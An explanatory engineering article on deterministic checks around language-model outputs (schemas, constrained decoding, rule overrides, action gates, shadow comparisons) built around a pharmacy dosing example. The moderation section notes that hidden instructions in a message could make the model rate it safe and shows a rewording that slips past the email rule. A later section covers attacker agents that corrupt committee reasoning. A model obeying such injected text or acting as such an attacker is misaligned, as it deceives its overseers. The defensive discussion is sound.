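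The weakest useful check tests whether the next program can read the output. Many pipelines ask the model for JSON, a text format in which each value has a named field. Part of the pharmacy's order might read `"dose_mg": 250, "times_per_day": 3`. A format check tries to parse this text as JSON and compares the result with a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of each value. An order with `"dose_mg": "250 mg"` fails because the schema requires a number. The schema doesn't specify the correct dose or drug, so an order for 200 mg instead of 250 mg passes, as does an order for the wrong drug.

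Software can also enforce the format while the model is writing, a technique called constrained decoding. At each step, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and blocks the rest with a filter called a mask. *XGrammar* (2024), which describes one engine for doing this, explains that the mask sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity. Those tokens then have a probability of zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the new probability of a token s as

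P_C(s) = P(s) / Z if the format allows s, and 0 if it does not

where P(s) is the model's original probability for s and Z is the total original probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose the model is about to fill in the number of doses a day, and the correct number is 3. It gives "3" a probability of 0.6, the word "three" 0.3 and "4" 0.1. The schema requires a digit, so the mask removes "three", which leaves Z at 0.7. The probability of "3" rises to 0.6/0.7, or 86%, and the probability of "4" rises to 14%. The mask therefore produces more right orders and more wrong ones. Because every order now parses, the format check no longer sends 30% of them to a pharmacist to type by hand.

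The engine has to know which tokens the grammar allows, which is hard because tokens don't always match the grammar's symbols. A grammar describes JSON in terms of brackets, quotation marks and values, but a single token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next field. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) note in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that an engine must work out how tokens correspond to grammar symbols, or it can't guarantee valid output. Existing methods took tens of minutes to do this for common grammars, and theirs prepares a grammar about 18 times faster.

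Even an exact engine guarantees only that a finished output fits the grammar. As *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out, it doesn't guarantee that the model will finish or that the content is right. If the server cuts an order off at a maximum length, the closing bracket may be missing, so the pharmacy still needs an ordinary format check afterwards.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small open models on 14 tasks, such as extracting the fields of a receipt, with and without constrained decoding. With constrained decoding, all five models produced output that fitted the schema on every task. Without it, the strongest model still did so on all 14, but the two weakest did so on only 11 each. Some of the content also improved. Two models had written receipt prices as text ("4.98" in quotation marks) where the schema required numbers,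 and the prices were correct once constrained decoding ruled out the quotation marks.

The schema did not prevent other errors. One task required a web search followed by an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, called only the search tool, and its output passed because the schema required only at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B called both tools and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." with nothing after the numbers. A stricter schema could have forced Qwen3-0.6B to add a second call, but Llama-3.2-1B's email suggests that the added call might have had no useful content.

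The added time depends on the engine. Chavan found that the engine described in *XGrammar* took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines, an older engine, took several seconds on average and up to 19.5 seconds for the most complex schema.

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes models reason worse. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a small model may need to write out intermediate steps, and that a rigid schema forces those steps into fields designed for other software. The model can then give a wrong answer that still fits the schema. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the reported losses to unequal comparisons, in which the constrained model also received a different prompt or had to answer in a different format.

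Their argument is partly mathematical. If the right answer consists of several tokens, constrained decoding divides its original probability by the Z of each step. Since no Z is greater than 1, the probability of the right answer cannot fall. They also tested this on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several names. One model reasoned freely, and a second model extracted the answer with or without a mask. The mask raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points for all six models, although for two of them the gain was much smaller than the spread between runs.

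The proof assumes the reasoning stays the same, so it does not contradict *The Constraint Tax* on cases where the schema constrains the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues accept that reasoning inside JSON can do worse than free reasoning. The pharmacy could avoid the dispute by letting its model reason in ordinary text and applying the mask only to the final order.

The proof also assumes that the schema permits the right answer. If the pharmacy's schema allowed only whole milligrams and a doctor prescribed 2.5 mg, the model could not write the correct order. It would have to write a whole number, perhaps 2, 3 or 25, which would pass the format check. Without the mask, the model might write 2.5. The format check would then reject the order, the pharmacist would type it instead, and somebody would probably notice the fault in the schema.

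### Valid JSON with nothing in it

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew and compliance staff. The engineers had a language model write the whole summary from the full log. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. Some sections lacked subfields and others held empty lists. A crew member reading such a summary could not tell whether the shift was uneventful or the model had left events out.

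All the logs were synthetic, so the 0% score does not estimate how such a system would do on real ones. But the same outputs scored 100% on the format check, which shows how little a format score can measure.

The engineers then checked each field of the summary and found that the values of more than half were already in the log. They rebuilt the system in four passes.

1. Code copies the fields that exist in the log, such as times, entry numbers and severity levels.
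2. The model answers narrow questions, such as which section an entry belongs in, and attaches each answer to an entry number.
3. Code builds each record from the original log and adds only the fields assigned to the model. If the model has also supplied a value for a copied field and it differs from the log, the code keeps the log's value and records the attempt.
4. The model links each conclusion in the finished summary to log entries. Microsoft calls this the least validated pass.

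The first version of the new system met the data contract for 7 of 15 synthetic logs (47%). Every failure came from a shift in which the operator had recorded no system conditions, and the code had left the sections for them blank. The engineers changed the code to state in those sections what it had checked and that it had found nothing. Compliance rose to 73% and then to 100%, and stayed at 100% with a different model.

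These scores mostly measure the code, because the code writes every required section whichever model is in use. The scores don't measure whether the model put each entry in the right section, which still needs judgement.

The redesign helps the pharmacy because it prevents errors instead of catching them. Code should copy the child's weight from the hospital's records, and the model should never supply it. The same applies to the patient's number and the date. A person or system still has to read the drug, dose and frequency from free text.

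### Rules that can only block

A hard rule searches text for a specified pattern and blocks the item if it finds one, whatever the model concluded. *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from Temporal, which makes software for running multi-step jobs, applies such rules to content moderation. The model (Claude, in the example) classifies a user's message as safe, needing review or to be blocked, and gives its reasoning. Code then searches the original message for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses.

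In the recipe's example, the message praises a product and invites readers to write to an email address for a special deal. The model classifies it as safe, but the code finds the address and changes the verdict to "block". The new verdict includes a flag showing that a rule overrode the model, along with the rule's reason. The model's original classification and reasoning follow in square brackets, so a reviewer can see both verdicts.

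The rules can change a verdict to "block" but not to "safe". Adding a rule can therefore reduce false acceptances but not false rejections, because no rule can release a harmless message that the model has blocked. The same restriction suits the pharmacy, where a rule might send every prescription for a listed high-risk drug to the pharmacist, but no rule would queue an order that the model had declined to write.

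The code checks the original message, so text that manipulates the model cannot disable the rule. If hidden instructions in a message caused the model to classify it as safe, the email address would still match. A user could get around the rule by writing "john dot doe at example dot com", which a person or a language model would easily recognise as an email address.

The recipe's log also omits some cases in which a rule would have matched. If the model has already chosen "block", the code returns that verdict without running the rules, so the override flag counts only the cases in which a rule and the model disagreed. To learn how often each rule applies, a team would have to run the rules every time. Temporal offers the recipe as a pattern with two worked examples and gives no error rates.

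### Logic and matching applied to content

Blocking a pattern doesn't show that the remaining content is complete or correct. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) presents a system that checks reports on damaged medical devices for both completeness and correctness. A court-recognised expert in Germany writes these reports. Confidentiality rules prevent him from sending case data to an outside service, so the system runs a small model of eight billion parameters on local hardware.

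Before the model writes a section, a logic program checks whether there is enough information to write it. The program uses tableaux, a standard method that breaks a condition into parts that must all hold and branches that offer alternatives. For a description of damage, one branch requires the device's type, serial number and category. The other requires the category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If the serial number is missing, the first branch fails, but the second can still succeed. The program blocks the model only if both fail. If the input contains a safety-critical term, another rule requires the expert to also supply a failure mode and a risk class.

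After the model has written the section, the system compares it with the source material. It extracts dates, numbers and identifiers with patterns and compares them exactly, allowing for differences in format. It would accept 03.11.2024 for 2024-11-03 but flag the identifier BF-1HTJO if the source has BF-1HTJ0, with a zero at the end. Free text has no exact match, so the system scores each statement's similarity to the source and applies a threshold. It uses several similarity measures, and some rely on a trained language model, so this part of the check is a learned test.

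The researchers planted errors in authentic report text and ran each component 100 times.

| What the component covers | Method | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Tableaux logic | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers, identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

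The 100% is unsurprising, because testing whether a required field is filled in leaves little room for error. The 83% is more informative. Comparing two identifiers is exact, but the check still missed about one planted error in six because code has to find a value in the prose before it can compare it. Sigloch and Benzmüller note that the results depend on how well their patterns cover the domain. The pharmacy's short parser has the same weakness, since it can misread its input even though its comparison never fails.

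The logic program took less than 20 milliseconds, while checking statements took an average of 16.6 seconds per chapter. The table lists only errors caught, so it doesn't show how often the components flag correct text. The study also didn't remove components one at a time to measure what each contributes.

The expert completed three reports with the whole system and three without it, and the system reduced his working time by 30%. He spent half as long writing but twice as long on the final review. Six reports by one person are weak evidence, but they suggest that checks like these leave the reviewer with a lot of work.

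### Rules about which choices fit together

Some content checks need no source text because their rules concern how the parts of an output relate to one another. *Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring* (Ibrahim, 2026) tested one on software requirements. A company that sells many versions of a product keeps a master list of possible requirements, linked as parents and children. A language model reads a short description of a project and picks the requirements the project needs. A validator applies four rules after each proposal.

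- If a requirement is selected, its mandatory children must be too.
- Where the list offers exclusive alternatives, such as two databases, the selection must include exactly one.
- Where it offers a set such as export formats, the selection must include at least one.
- Every selected requirement except the root must have a selected parent.

If a proposal breaks a rule, the validator returns an error naming the rule and the item, and the model tries again. In one run, for a small business that wanted to keep electronic records, the model left out a mandatory item on display markings. The validator reported the missing item, and the model added it.

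Ibrahim ran Llama 3.1 8B on 37 project descriptions. With the validator, two of the 37 final selections (5.4%) broke at least one rule. Ibrahim estimated from the logs that 19 (51.4%) would have done so without it, assuming that any project with at least one rejected proposal would have ended with a violation. He did not run the system again without the validator.

This assumption could be wrong in either direction, because the model might have corrected itself later or made further mistakes. Ibrahim separately ran a plain Llama 3.1 model on the same descriptions, and it broke a rule in 64.9% of them. That run used a different setup, so it doesn't isolate the validator's effect either, but it makes the 51.4% plausible. Having the model answer five times and taking the majority vote lowered the rate only slightly, to 62.2%.

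The validator rejected the two remaining bad selections, but the model failed to repair them and the system output them anyway. Ibrahim attributes this to a limit of 150 model calls, although the longest run reported in the paper took 101. Whatever the cause, if the system had withheld every selection that failed validation, the output would have contained no violations and two projects would have gone to an analyst.

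A larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, finished all 37 projects without a violation when paired with the same validator, but only 72% of its choices matched the reference answers, compared with 94% for Llama. These percentages are rough because Ibrahim had hand-made reference answers for only three projects. Still, a selection can obey all four rules and include things the customer didn't ask for, which the validator cannot detect. The validator used less than 0.4% of the running time.

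### Gates on actions

Some models propose actions, such as running a command or opening a valve, and whether an action is acceptable depends on the state of the world when it runs. In the pharmacy example, an order for 250 mg three times a day is within the child's limit. But if the model submits the order twice, the limit rule accepts both, and the child is due to receive 1,500 mg a day. To prevent this, the gate has to check each new order against those already in the queue.

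A gate on actions compares a structured proposal with data that the model does not control. It checks whether the user or program is allowed to take that kind of action, whether the action's preconditions currently hold, and whether its parameters are within their limits. If any test fails, the action doesn't run.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed deterministic check for language models that advise industrial plant operators. A model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong response. For example, it might recognise a loss of cooling in a reactor but rely on a faulty flow sensor or propose a step that only a supervisor may take. ADMITBench therefore judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. The model's proposal becomes a record that lists the action, the evidence cited, the checks already performed, the authority claimed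 and the recovery plan, and code tests this record in five steps.

1. The record is complete, and everything it refers to exists in the description of the plant.
2. The evidence is available, recent and consistent with the plant's state.
3. The record addresses the hazard that matters for this decision, or passes the decision to a person.
4. The model's level of authority and the plant's procedures permit the action.
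5. A rule or a simulation predicts no unacceptable physical consequences within a set period, which the model cannot shorten.

A model has one of three levels of authority: it can only give advice, it can propose limited corrections for a person to approve, or it can act within a fixed range. Its authority can shrink during an emergency or when a sensor fails, but a request in the model's output can't expand it. Waiting, verifying a reading and calling a supervisor all count as actions, so a model loses no marks for choosing one of them when the evidence is poor.

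An action that fails any step is ineligible. Only eligible actions receive an overall score, which is weighted 15% for the quality of the evidence, 15% for understanding of the hazard, 20% for admissibility, 30% for physical consequences and 20% for usefulness. With a plain weighted average and no eligibility rule, an action that the model had no authority to take could score 80% by getting zero for admissibility and full marks for everything else.

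ADMITBench scores recorded proposals offline and does not screen a model's live proposals to a real plant. Its first release covers a cooled chemical reactor and a distillation column, including a case in which the right response is to hand the decision to someone with more authority. Misra and colleagues report no results for any model, so there is no evidence yet of how often current models would pass. They also warn that the verdicts, though repeatable, depend on the quality of the plant description that engineers have written. If a procedure is missing from that description, the gate will give the same wrong verdict every time.

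The state a live gate reads may also change before the action runs, a weakness that an offline benchmark can't reveal. For example, two copies of the pharmacy's order could arrive together, and the gate would check each against a queue that doesn't yet contain the other. To prevent this, the gate would have to lock the child's record while it tests an order and adds it to the queue.

### Solvers and physics

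Separate limits can each be reasonable and still conflict. Suppose the pharmacy's drug needs at least 300 mg per dose to work and at least three doses a day. The smallest effective daily total is then 900 mg, which is more than this child's limit of 800 mg. No order can satisfy all three rules, and a model whose orders are rejected could keep trying indefinitely. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that determines whether any combination of values meets a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Here it would report that none does, and the prescription could go straight to the pharmacist.

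GURU, which Grosvenor and colleagues built for aerospace engineering and space operations, uses such a solver. Language models translate what the user wants into records that state the type and unit of every value. Trained models propose and rank actions, and a rules engine checks each consequential action against written limits. Because the engine works on these records, it can reject a speed in the wrong unit before anyone uses it. It calls the solver when several limits interact. Then a validated physics program or a similar trusted algorithm calculates what would happen, and its result is final. A model's confidence can change the order in which the system examines proposals, but not whether it approves them.

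A physics check takes the current state and a proposed action, simulates the result and rejects the action if the predicted result crosses a limit. Grosvenor and colleagues propose one for a small nuclear reactor that would reject any control drum movement predicted to overheat the fuel, though their work is still partly a research plan. A physics check can detect a dangerous combination of values that are each permitted, which a list of limits would miss. But it needs accurate starting data and a simulation that includes the physical effect that makes the action dangerous.

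Simulations also take a lot of computation, so less demanding tests come first. Before simulating the airflow around an aircraft, GURU divides the space around it into a grid of cells. Deterministic code scores the grid on more than 30 quality measures and repairs it where necessary, and the simulation starts only once the grid meets set thresholds.

The main evidence for the rules engine is an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to measure its effect. The grids for 312 aircraft surfaces captured 98% of the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's skin, with the full system and 85% without the rules. The company that develops GURU ran the test with a grid generator it has since replaced, and reported the results in an earlier paper.

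The 13-point difference is a gain in grid quality and doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the rules would stop. Removing either of two learned components lowered the same measure more, by 23 and 18 points. The result supports combining rules with learned models, but the safety claim still rests mainly on the design.

### Comparison with learned judges

The Blocksworld experiments compared a model judge with a validator that had complete rules. Few real tasks have complete rules, and without them the result of such a comparison is less predictable.

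*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of finding a bad answer in a group. Language-model agents on a committee assessed claims about the climate and gave reasons for their verdicts. Some agents were attackers that reached the same verdict as the honest majority and cited real evidence but corrupted the reasoning, for instance by extending a finding to a longer period without saying so.

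One deterministic test compared the words in an agent's answer with the words that appeared in more than half of the other agents' answers. It divided the number of words the two sets shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and treated lower results as more suspicious. The main alternative was a trained encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

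The researchers scored each test by the probability that it would rank a random attack as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 50 claims, the word rule scored between 0.865 and 0.982, depending on the type of attack, and the encoder between 0.621 and 0.744. With a threshold that flagged 5% of honest answers, the rule caught between 38% and 80% of the attacks and the encoder at most 8%. The encoder did poorly largely because it had been trained to ignore small differences in wording, which were all that the attacks consisted of.

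GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored between 0.775 and 0.877 on a smaller set of ten claims. Its comparison with the word rule was uneven because GPT-4o was given one answer at a time with its evidence, while the word rule could compare each answer with the rest of the group. GPT-4o is also much less capable than current models.

The word rule may be less successful against a better-informed attacker. In half of the attacks, the attacker was told to imitate the honest agents' vocabulary, but no attacker knew about the rule or could practise against it. The rule also measures only whether an answer resembles the others, so it would flag nothing if ten agents made the same unsupported claim. Another deterministic rule, which compared the evidence cited by each agent, scored only 0.552 to 0.614 because the attackers cited real evidence.

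In a smaller test with eight claims, Xu and colleagues then limited the agents' answers to six words. Honest answers became almost identical, while the attacks stayed about as far from them as before, so comparing strings would nearly have been enough to tell them apart. The pharmacy gets the same advantage from its structured order.

Deterministic rules did much worse in an informal, non-peer-reviewed simulation of citation checking. The checker gave each citation 100 points and subtracted penalties for age, suspicious web domains and conspiratorial wording. It rejected 19 of about 52 fabricated citations, a recall (the share of bad items caught) of 37%, and none of the roughly 48 genuine ones. Fabricated health claims often passed because nothing in them triggered a penalty. The test set was artificial and the simulation included no learned judge, so it can't show that a judge would have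 done better.

Both results depend on how closely the rule matches the property of interest. An odd web domain only suggests that a citation is fabricated. Looking the document up in a register would also be deterministic, and would test directly whether it exists. The pharmacy's limit rule matches its property more closely, because the daily total is exactly what the limit restricts. No such rule can determine whether a prescription makes medical sense, so a person or a learned judge still has to decide that.

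| Kind of check | Properties it can cover | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Format check or constrained decoding | The output parses and has the required fields and types | Wrong or empty values in the right format; a schema that excludes the right answer |
| Copying fields from the source | Copied values match the record | Errors in the record; fields that need interpretation |
| Hard rule that can only block | No item containing a stated pattern gets through | Reworded content; the model's own false rejections |
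| Logic and matching on content | Required information is present; values match the source; choices are compatible | Values the code fails to find in text; valid choices that nobody wanted |
| Gate on actions | The action is permitted, its preconditions hold and its parameters are within limits | Missing procedures; a state that changes after the check |
| Constraint solver | All the written conditions hold together | Conditions nobody wrote; mistakes in translating the case into conditions |
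| Physics simulation | Predicted consequences stay within limits | Effects missing from the simulation; wrong starting data |

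## How does a deterministic shadow run beside the model?

The pharmacy's shadow reads the prescription separately and compares the result with the model's order, so it can catch errors like the 200 mg dose that the limit rule accepted.

Amazon Pharmacy has tested a similar comparison on real prescriptions. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called MEDIC, part of which breaks the doctor's directions and a technician's typed version into components, such as dose and frequency, and flags any that differ. In live use, MEDIC reduced near misses (errors that pharmacists caught before they reached a patient) by 33%. Another part of MEDIC suggests directions to the technician, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the comparison alone. MEDIC also uses a small trained model to pick out the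 components, whereas the pharmacy's shadow is ordinary code throughout.

### One prescription through the stage

Suppose the pharmacy extends its short parser to find the drug's name in the hospital's drug list. The stage then runs as follows.

```
process(prescription):
    case   = freeze(prescription, child_record, drug_list, limits)
    model  = ask_model(case)       # may fail or time out
    shadow = parse(case)           # no writes, no network
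    m, s   = standard_form(model), standard_form(shadow)

    for field in [drug, dose, unit, times_per_day]:
        result[field] = compare(field, m[field], s[field])
                                   # agree, disagree or no answer
    accept = complete(m) and within_limit(m, case)
    if mode == ENFORCING and any result is "disagree":
        accept = false

    write_log(case, model, shadow, result, accept, mode, versions)
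    if accept: add m to the dispensing queue
    else:      send the prescription to a pharmacist
```

The first step is to make one read-only copy of everything either component may use. Without this copy, the two could disagree even when neither had made a mistake. For example, if a prescription was for 12.5 mg per kg and a nurse corrected the child's weight from 18 kg to 20 kg after one component had read it but before the other had, the first would calculate 225 mg and the second 250 mg.

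*Move Fast and Fix Things* describes how GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, replaced the code that merges changes to a project. Its engineers used a library called Scientist to run the old and new code on the same requests and compare the results. Some results differed only in their timestamps because the new code read the clock separately. The engineers eliminated those mismatches by passing the same time to both versions.

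A frozen copy can also go out of date. Before releasing an order, the gate should check whether the child's record has changed since the copy was made. If it has, the stage should start again.

The shadow must not change anything outside itself. GitHub uses its Scientist library only on code that reads data, according to *Scientist*, the post that announced version 1.0. New code that wrote to the same database could alter what users see. The pharmacy's parser should likewise not reserve stock or send alerts. The stage should also keep the parser's answer out of the model's prompt, because a model that copied the answer would agree with it every time.

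The stage writes the log record before it queues the order. If the write fails, the stage does not queue the order, so every queued order has a record.

### Rules for comparing fields

Before comparing the answers, code puts both into one standard form. Each field then has its own rule.

| Field | Rule | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Convert names to codes with an equivalence table, then match exactly | paracetamol, acetaminophen | hydroxyzine, hydralazine |
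| Unit | Apply fixed conversions, then match exactly | 0.25 g, 250 mg | 250 mg, 250 micrograms |
| Dose written in the prescription | Match exactly | 250, 250.0 | 250, 200 |
| Dose calculated from weight | Allow a difference of up to 1 mg | 246, 246.25 | 246, 264 |
| Times a day | Convert phrases to numbers with an equivalence table, then match exactly | "three times a day", "3x daily" | three, four |

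Drug names need to match exactly because hydroxyzine and hydralazine are different drugs with similar spellings. Numbers need a small tolerance when one component rounds and the other doesn't. A tolerance of 20% would accept 200 mg in place of 250 mg, which is the error the pharmacy built the shadow to catch.

The equivalence tables are part of the specification. Someone with clinical authority has to decide, for example, whether "every eight hours" means the same as "three times a day" when the child would have to wake up for one of the doses. A wrong entry makes the comparison treat two different orders as equivalent every time.

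The parser cannot compute an answer for some prescriptions. *Structuring medication signeturs as a language regression task*, a study of doctors' written directions, gives the examples "take 1-3 pills a day" and "as directed". Nobody can interpret the second without the patient's chart. The parser should return "no answer" for such prescriptions, and the log must count these separately from agreements and disagreements. If the parser can parse 8,000 of 10,000 prescriptions and disagrees with the model on 240, the disagreement rate is 3% of the 8,000. Dividing by 10,000 gives 2.4%, which counts the 2,000 unchecked prescriptions as agreements.

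MEDIC's results show how much withholding suggestions can help. Its safety rules stop it from suggesting directions when, for example, the frequency is missing or a component conflicts with the drug database. The rules blocked suggestions for roughly a fifth of 1,200 test prescriptions. On the rest, a rival model trained on 1.5 million examples would have caused 0.58 times as many near misses as MEDIC. Across all 1,200, it would have caused 1.51 times as many, because it also gave confident answers to the difficult prescriptions. People still had to write the directions when MEDIC made no suggestion.

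### Why comparing free text gives false disagreements

If the model wrote "Give 250 mg three times daily" and the parser returned "250 mg, 3 times a day", a character-by-character comparison would report a disagreement. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how often older models gave the same answer in different words. They ran GPT-4o ten times on a set of logic questions at temperature zero. All ten runs gave the same answer for 99.6% of the questions but the same text for only 36.8%.

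Current models show the same gap. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent 70 requests to each of 14 commercial deployments (models reached through a particular provider or cloud service), five times each in one day. Each request asked whether documents about a medical device met a requirement. GPT-6 Astra, through OpenAI's own service, changed its verdict on six of the 70 requests, the passages it cited as evidence on 11, and its full text on all 70. A pharmacy that compared full texts would have stopped all 70 requests.

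Scoring texts by similarity causes the opposite problem. Pais and colleagues found that standard similarity measures can score "every 4 hours" and "every 12 hours" as nearly the same, although the first gives three times as many doses.

A language model could judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, use one to treat "2012" and "year 2012" as equivalent. When they repeated each question 50 times, 1% to 7% of answers differed from the most common one under exact matching, compared with about 1% or less in most tests when a model judged equivalence. But on 2,000 labelled pairs of sentences, the judges they tested were right only about 94% of the time. Comparing fields with ordinary code avoids these errors and keeps the comparison deterministic.

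### Observing, enforcing and release shadowing

The stage only logs disagreements in observing mode, but in enforcing mode a disagreement can stop an order. The limit rule applies in both modes. Observing mode doesn't stop the 200 mg order, so pharmacists have to keep checking orders as they did before the pharmacy added the shadow.

Release shadowing compares a program's next version with its current one. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing*, a page of its engineering handbook, describes tools that compare the two versions' responses. A pharmacy's release-shadowing test of a new model would end when the model launched or the team rejected it. A deterministic shadow instead compares the model with a different kind of program and keeps running after launch.

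The pharmacy can compare the new model's unused orders with the parser's answers. *Shadow Traffic for AI Systems*, a blog post for engineers, recommends running deterministic checks on every copied request and a model judge on only a few percent, because the judge is slow and expensive.

### Separating disagreement from noise

Some disagreements occur only because the model's answer varies between runs. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015), the announcement of a tool for release shadowing, describes a way to measure this variation. Diffy sends every request to three copies of a program. One runs the new code, and the other two, called the primary and the secondary, run the old code. Any difference between the outputs of these two must be noise.

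A single request isn't enough to identify noise. Twitter's example is a response that contains a random true-or-false value. The primary and secondary match half of the time, and the new code differs from the primary half of the time, so a quarter of requests appear to show a fault in the new code. Diffy therefore compares how often the responses differ over many requests. If the new code differs from the primary about as often as the secondary does, Diffy ignores the difference.

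This self-comparison rate can be substantial for language models. In Suzuki's tests, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own service gave different verdicts on the same request 8.1% of the time. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 went through 1,131 research records twice to decide which to keep, and the two runs disagreed on 94 of them (8.3%). The rate also depends on the system around the model. *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same value in all three runs for 88.4% of fields in the baseline setup and 93.5% with the study's system.

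Suppose the pharmacy takes 1,000 prescriptions that the parser can read and runs the model twice on frozen copies of each. The two runs differ on 20 prescriptions, or 2%. The first run disagrees with the parser on 50, or 5%.

The 2% disagreement between two runs of the model can't simply be subtracted from its 5% disagreement with the parser, because only the model's answers vary between runs. If the model makes a random error on 1% of prescriptions, two runs will differ on almost 2%, since either run can be wrong, but one run will differ from a correct parser on only 1%. The variation could also be concentrated in 40 ambiguous prescriptions, each of which the model reads correctly half the time. Two runs would then differ on about 20, and one run would also differ from the parser on about 20. As long as the parser matches the model's more common answer in the cases that vary, noise accounts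 for roughly 10 to 20 of the 50 disagreements, and at least 30 need another explanation.

To find them, the pharmacy runs the model five more times on each of the 50. In 35 cases, the model gives the same answer every time and still disagrees with the parser. In the other 15, its answer varies. The split is approximate, because five identical runs are weak evidence of stability. Suzuki points out that they rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run. At 45%, all five runs would still match about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

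The pharmacy should also spread the runs over several days. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs on each day of Suzuki's tests, but one or two of its 70 verdicts changed from the first day to the second.

### When to start enforcing

A disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong. GitHub's engineers found several faults in the old merge code they had trusted. One merge had 768 conflicts, and the old program returned the number of conflicts as its exit code, which can hold only the values 0 to 255. Because 768 is three times 256, the exit code wrapped around to 0, which meant success.

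A pharmacist therefore reads the 50 pharmacy prescriptions on which the model and the parser disagree. The model is wrong in 27, including all 15 in which its answer varied. The parser is wrong in 20, and three prescriptions are ambiguous. In 18 of the parser's 20 errors, the doctor wrote something like "increase from 125 mg to 250 mg", and the parser took the first number.

If the hospital handles 2,000 prescriptions a day and the parser can read 1,600 of them, enforcing the check now would stop about 80 orders a day, including 32 correct ones. If the pharmacy fixes the parser's error on dose increases, the check would stop about 51 orders a day, including three correct ones. Before relying on those figures, the team should test the new parser on prescriptions other than those used to find the error.

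Someone should also read a sample of the orders on which the model and parser agree, because both can be wrong. If a pharmacist finds no errors in 300 of them, the error rate among such orders is probably below 1%.

GitHub started its comparison on 1% of requests and fixed faults for four days. It switched to the new merge code after running the comparison on every request for 24 hours with no mismatches or slow runs. The pharmacy can copy the gradual start, but it shouldn't wait for a day with no mismatches, because the bad orders that the shadow is meant to stop also count as mismatches. It should decide beforehand how many stopped orders its pharmacists can handle each day and what share of them must contain real errors. It can also enforce one field at a time, starting with the drug and unit if those comparisons prove reliable first.

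*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) provides some evidence of what enforcement can achieve. It reports results from a hackathon team whose system paid an invoice only if both a language model and coded checks approved it. Of 300 synthetic invoices that the system should not have paid, the model alone paid 178, the coded checks alone paid 89 and the combination paid none. The combination also held back 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. In a test on a separate set, before the team added some of the checks, the combination paid 29 of 600 bad invoices. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the team's files and did not rerun the tests.

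### Running order and time limits

The model and the shadow can run at the same time or one after the other. If the model takes two seconds and the parser five milliseconds, running them in sequence adds almost no delay and is simpler. If the shadow instead ran a three-second simulation, the total would be five seconds in sequence and three in parallel. Scientist runs its two versions in random order so that neither consistently benefits from going first or second.

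In observing mode, the shadow can run on the frozen copy after the order has left and add no delay, but the gate has to wait for the shadow in enforcing mode.

Timeouts belong in their own category, separate from agreements and disagreements. Most of the early mismatches in GitHub's merge experiment happened because the old code timed out, and the engineers set those cases aside before looking for wrong results. Handschuh and colleagues similarly treat a failed call, a badly formatted reply, an unclear judgment and a missing fact as four separate results.

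The right response to a timeout depends on which component is late. *Deterministic First, LLM Second* (Longshore) is a programmer's account of a system that screens software submissions, in which coded rules give the verdict and a model only adds a summary. The model gets one attempt and five seconds, and if it fails, the verdict goes out without a summary. The pharmacy's model writes the order itself, so if it times out, there is nothing to queue and a pharmacist takes over. If the model's answer arrives late, the stage should log it but never queue it, because the child could end up with two orders.

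The pharmacy needs to decide in advance what happens if the parser crashes in enforcing mode. Handschuh and colleagues describe a strict version of their design, which holds the case when an answer is missing, and a looser one, which continues with the remaining checks. During an outage, the strict version would send every prescription to a pharmacist. The looser one would leave only the limit rule to stop a bad order, and the log should record that the shadow was not running.

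### What to log for replay

An engineer who investigates an order next month needs to know exactly which components produced it.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model name requested, name reported by the provider, service used and settings | The same name can cover different behaviour |
| Full prompt and output schema | A change to either can alter individual fields |
| Versions of the parser, comparison code and rules | A fix can reverse an old verdict |
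| Versions of the drug list, limits and equivalence tables, and the child's record as frozen | The same code gives different results with different data |
| Both raw answers, their standard forms, each field's result, the mode and the verdict | They show why the order passed or stopped |
| Times, timeouts and malformed replies | Deleting failures makes the system look more reliable |
| Version of the log format | Later software has to read old records correctly |

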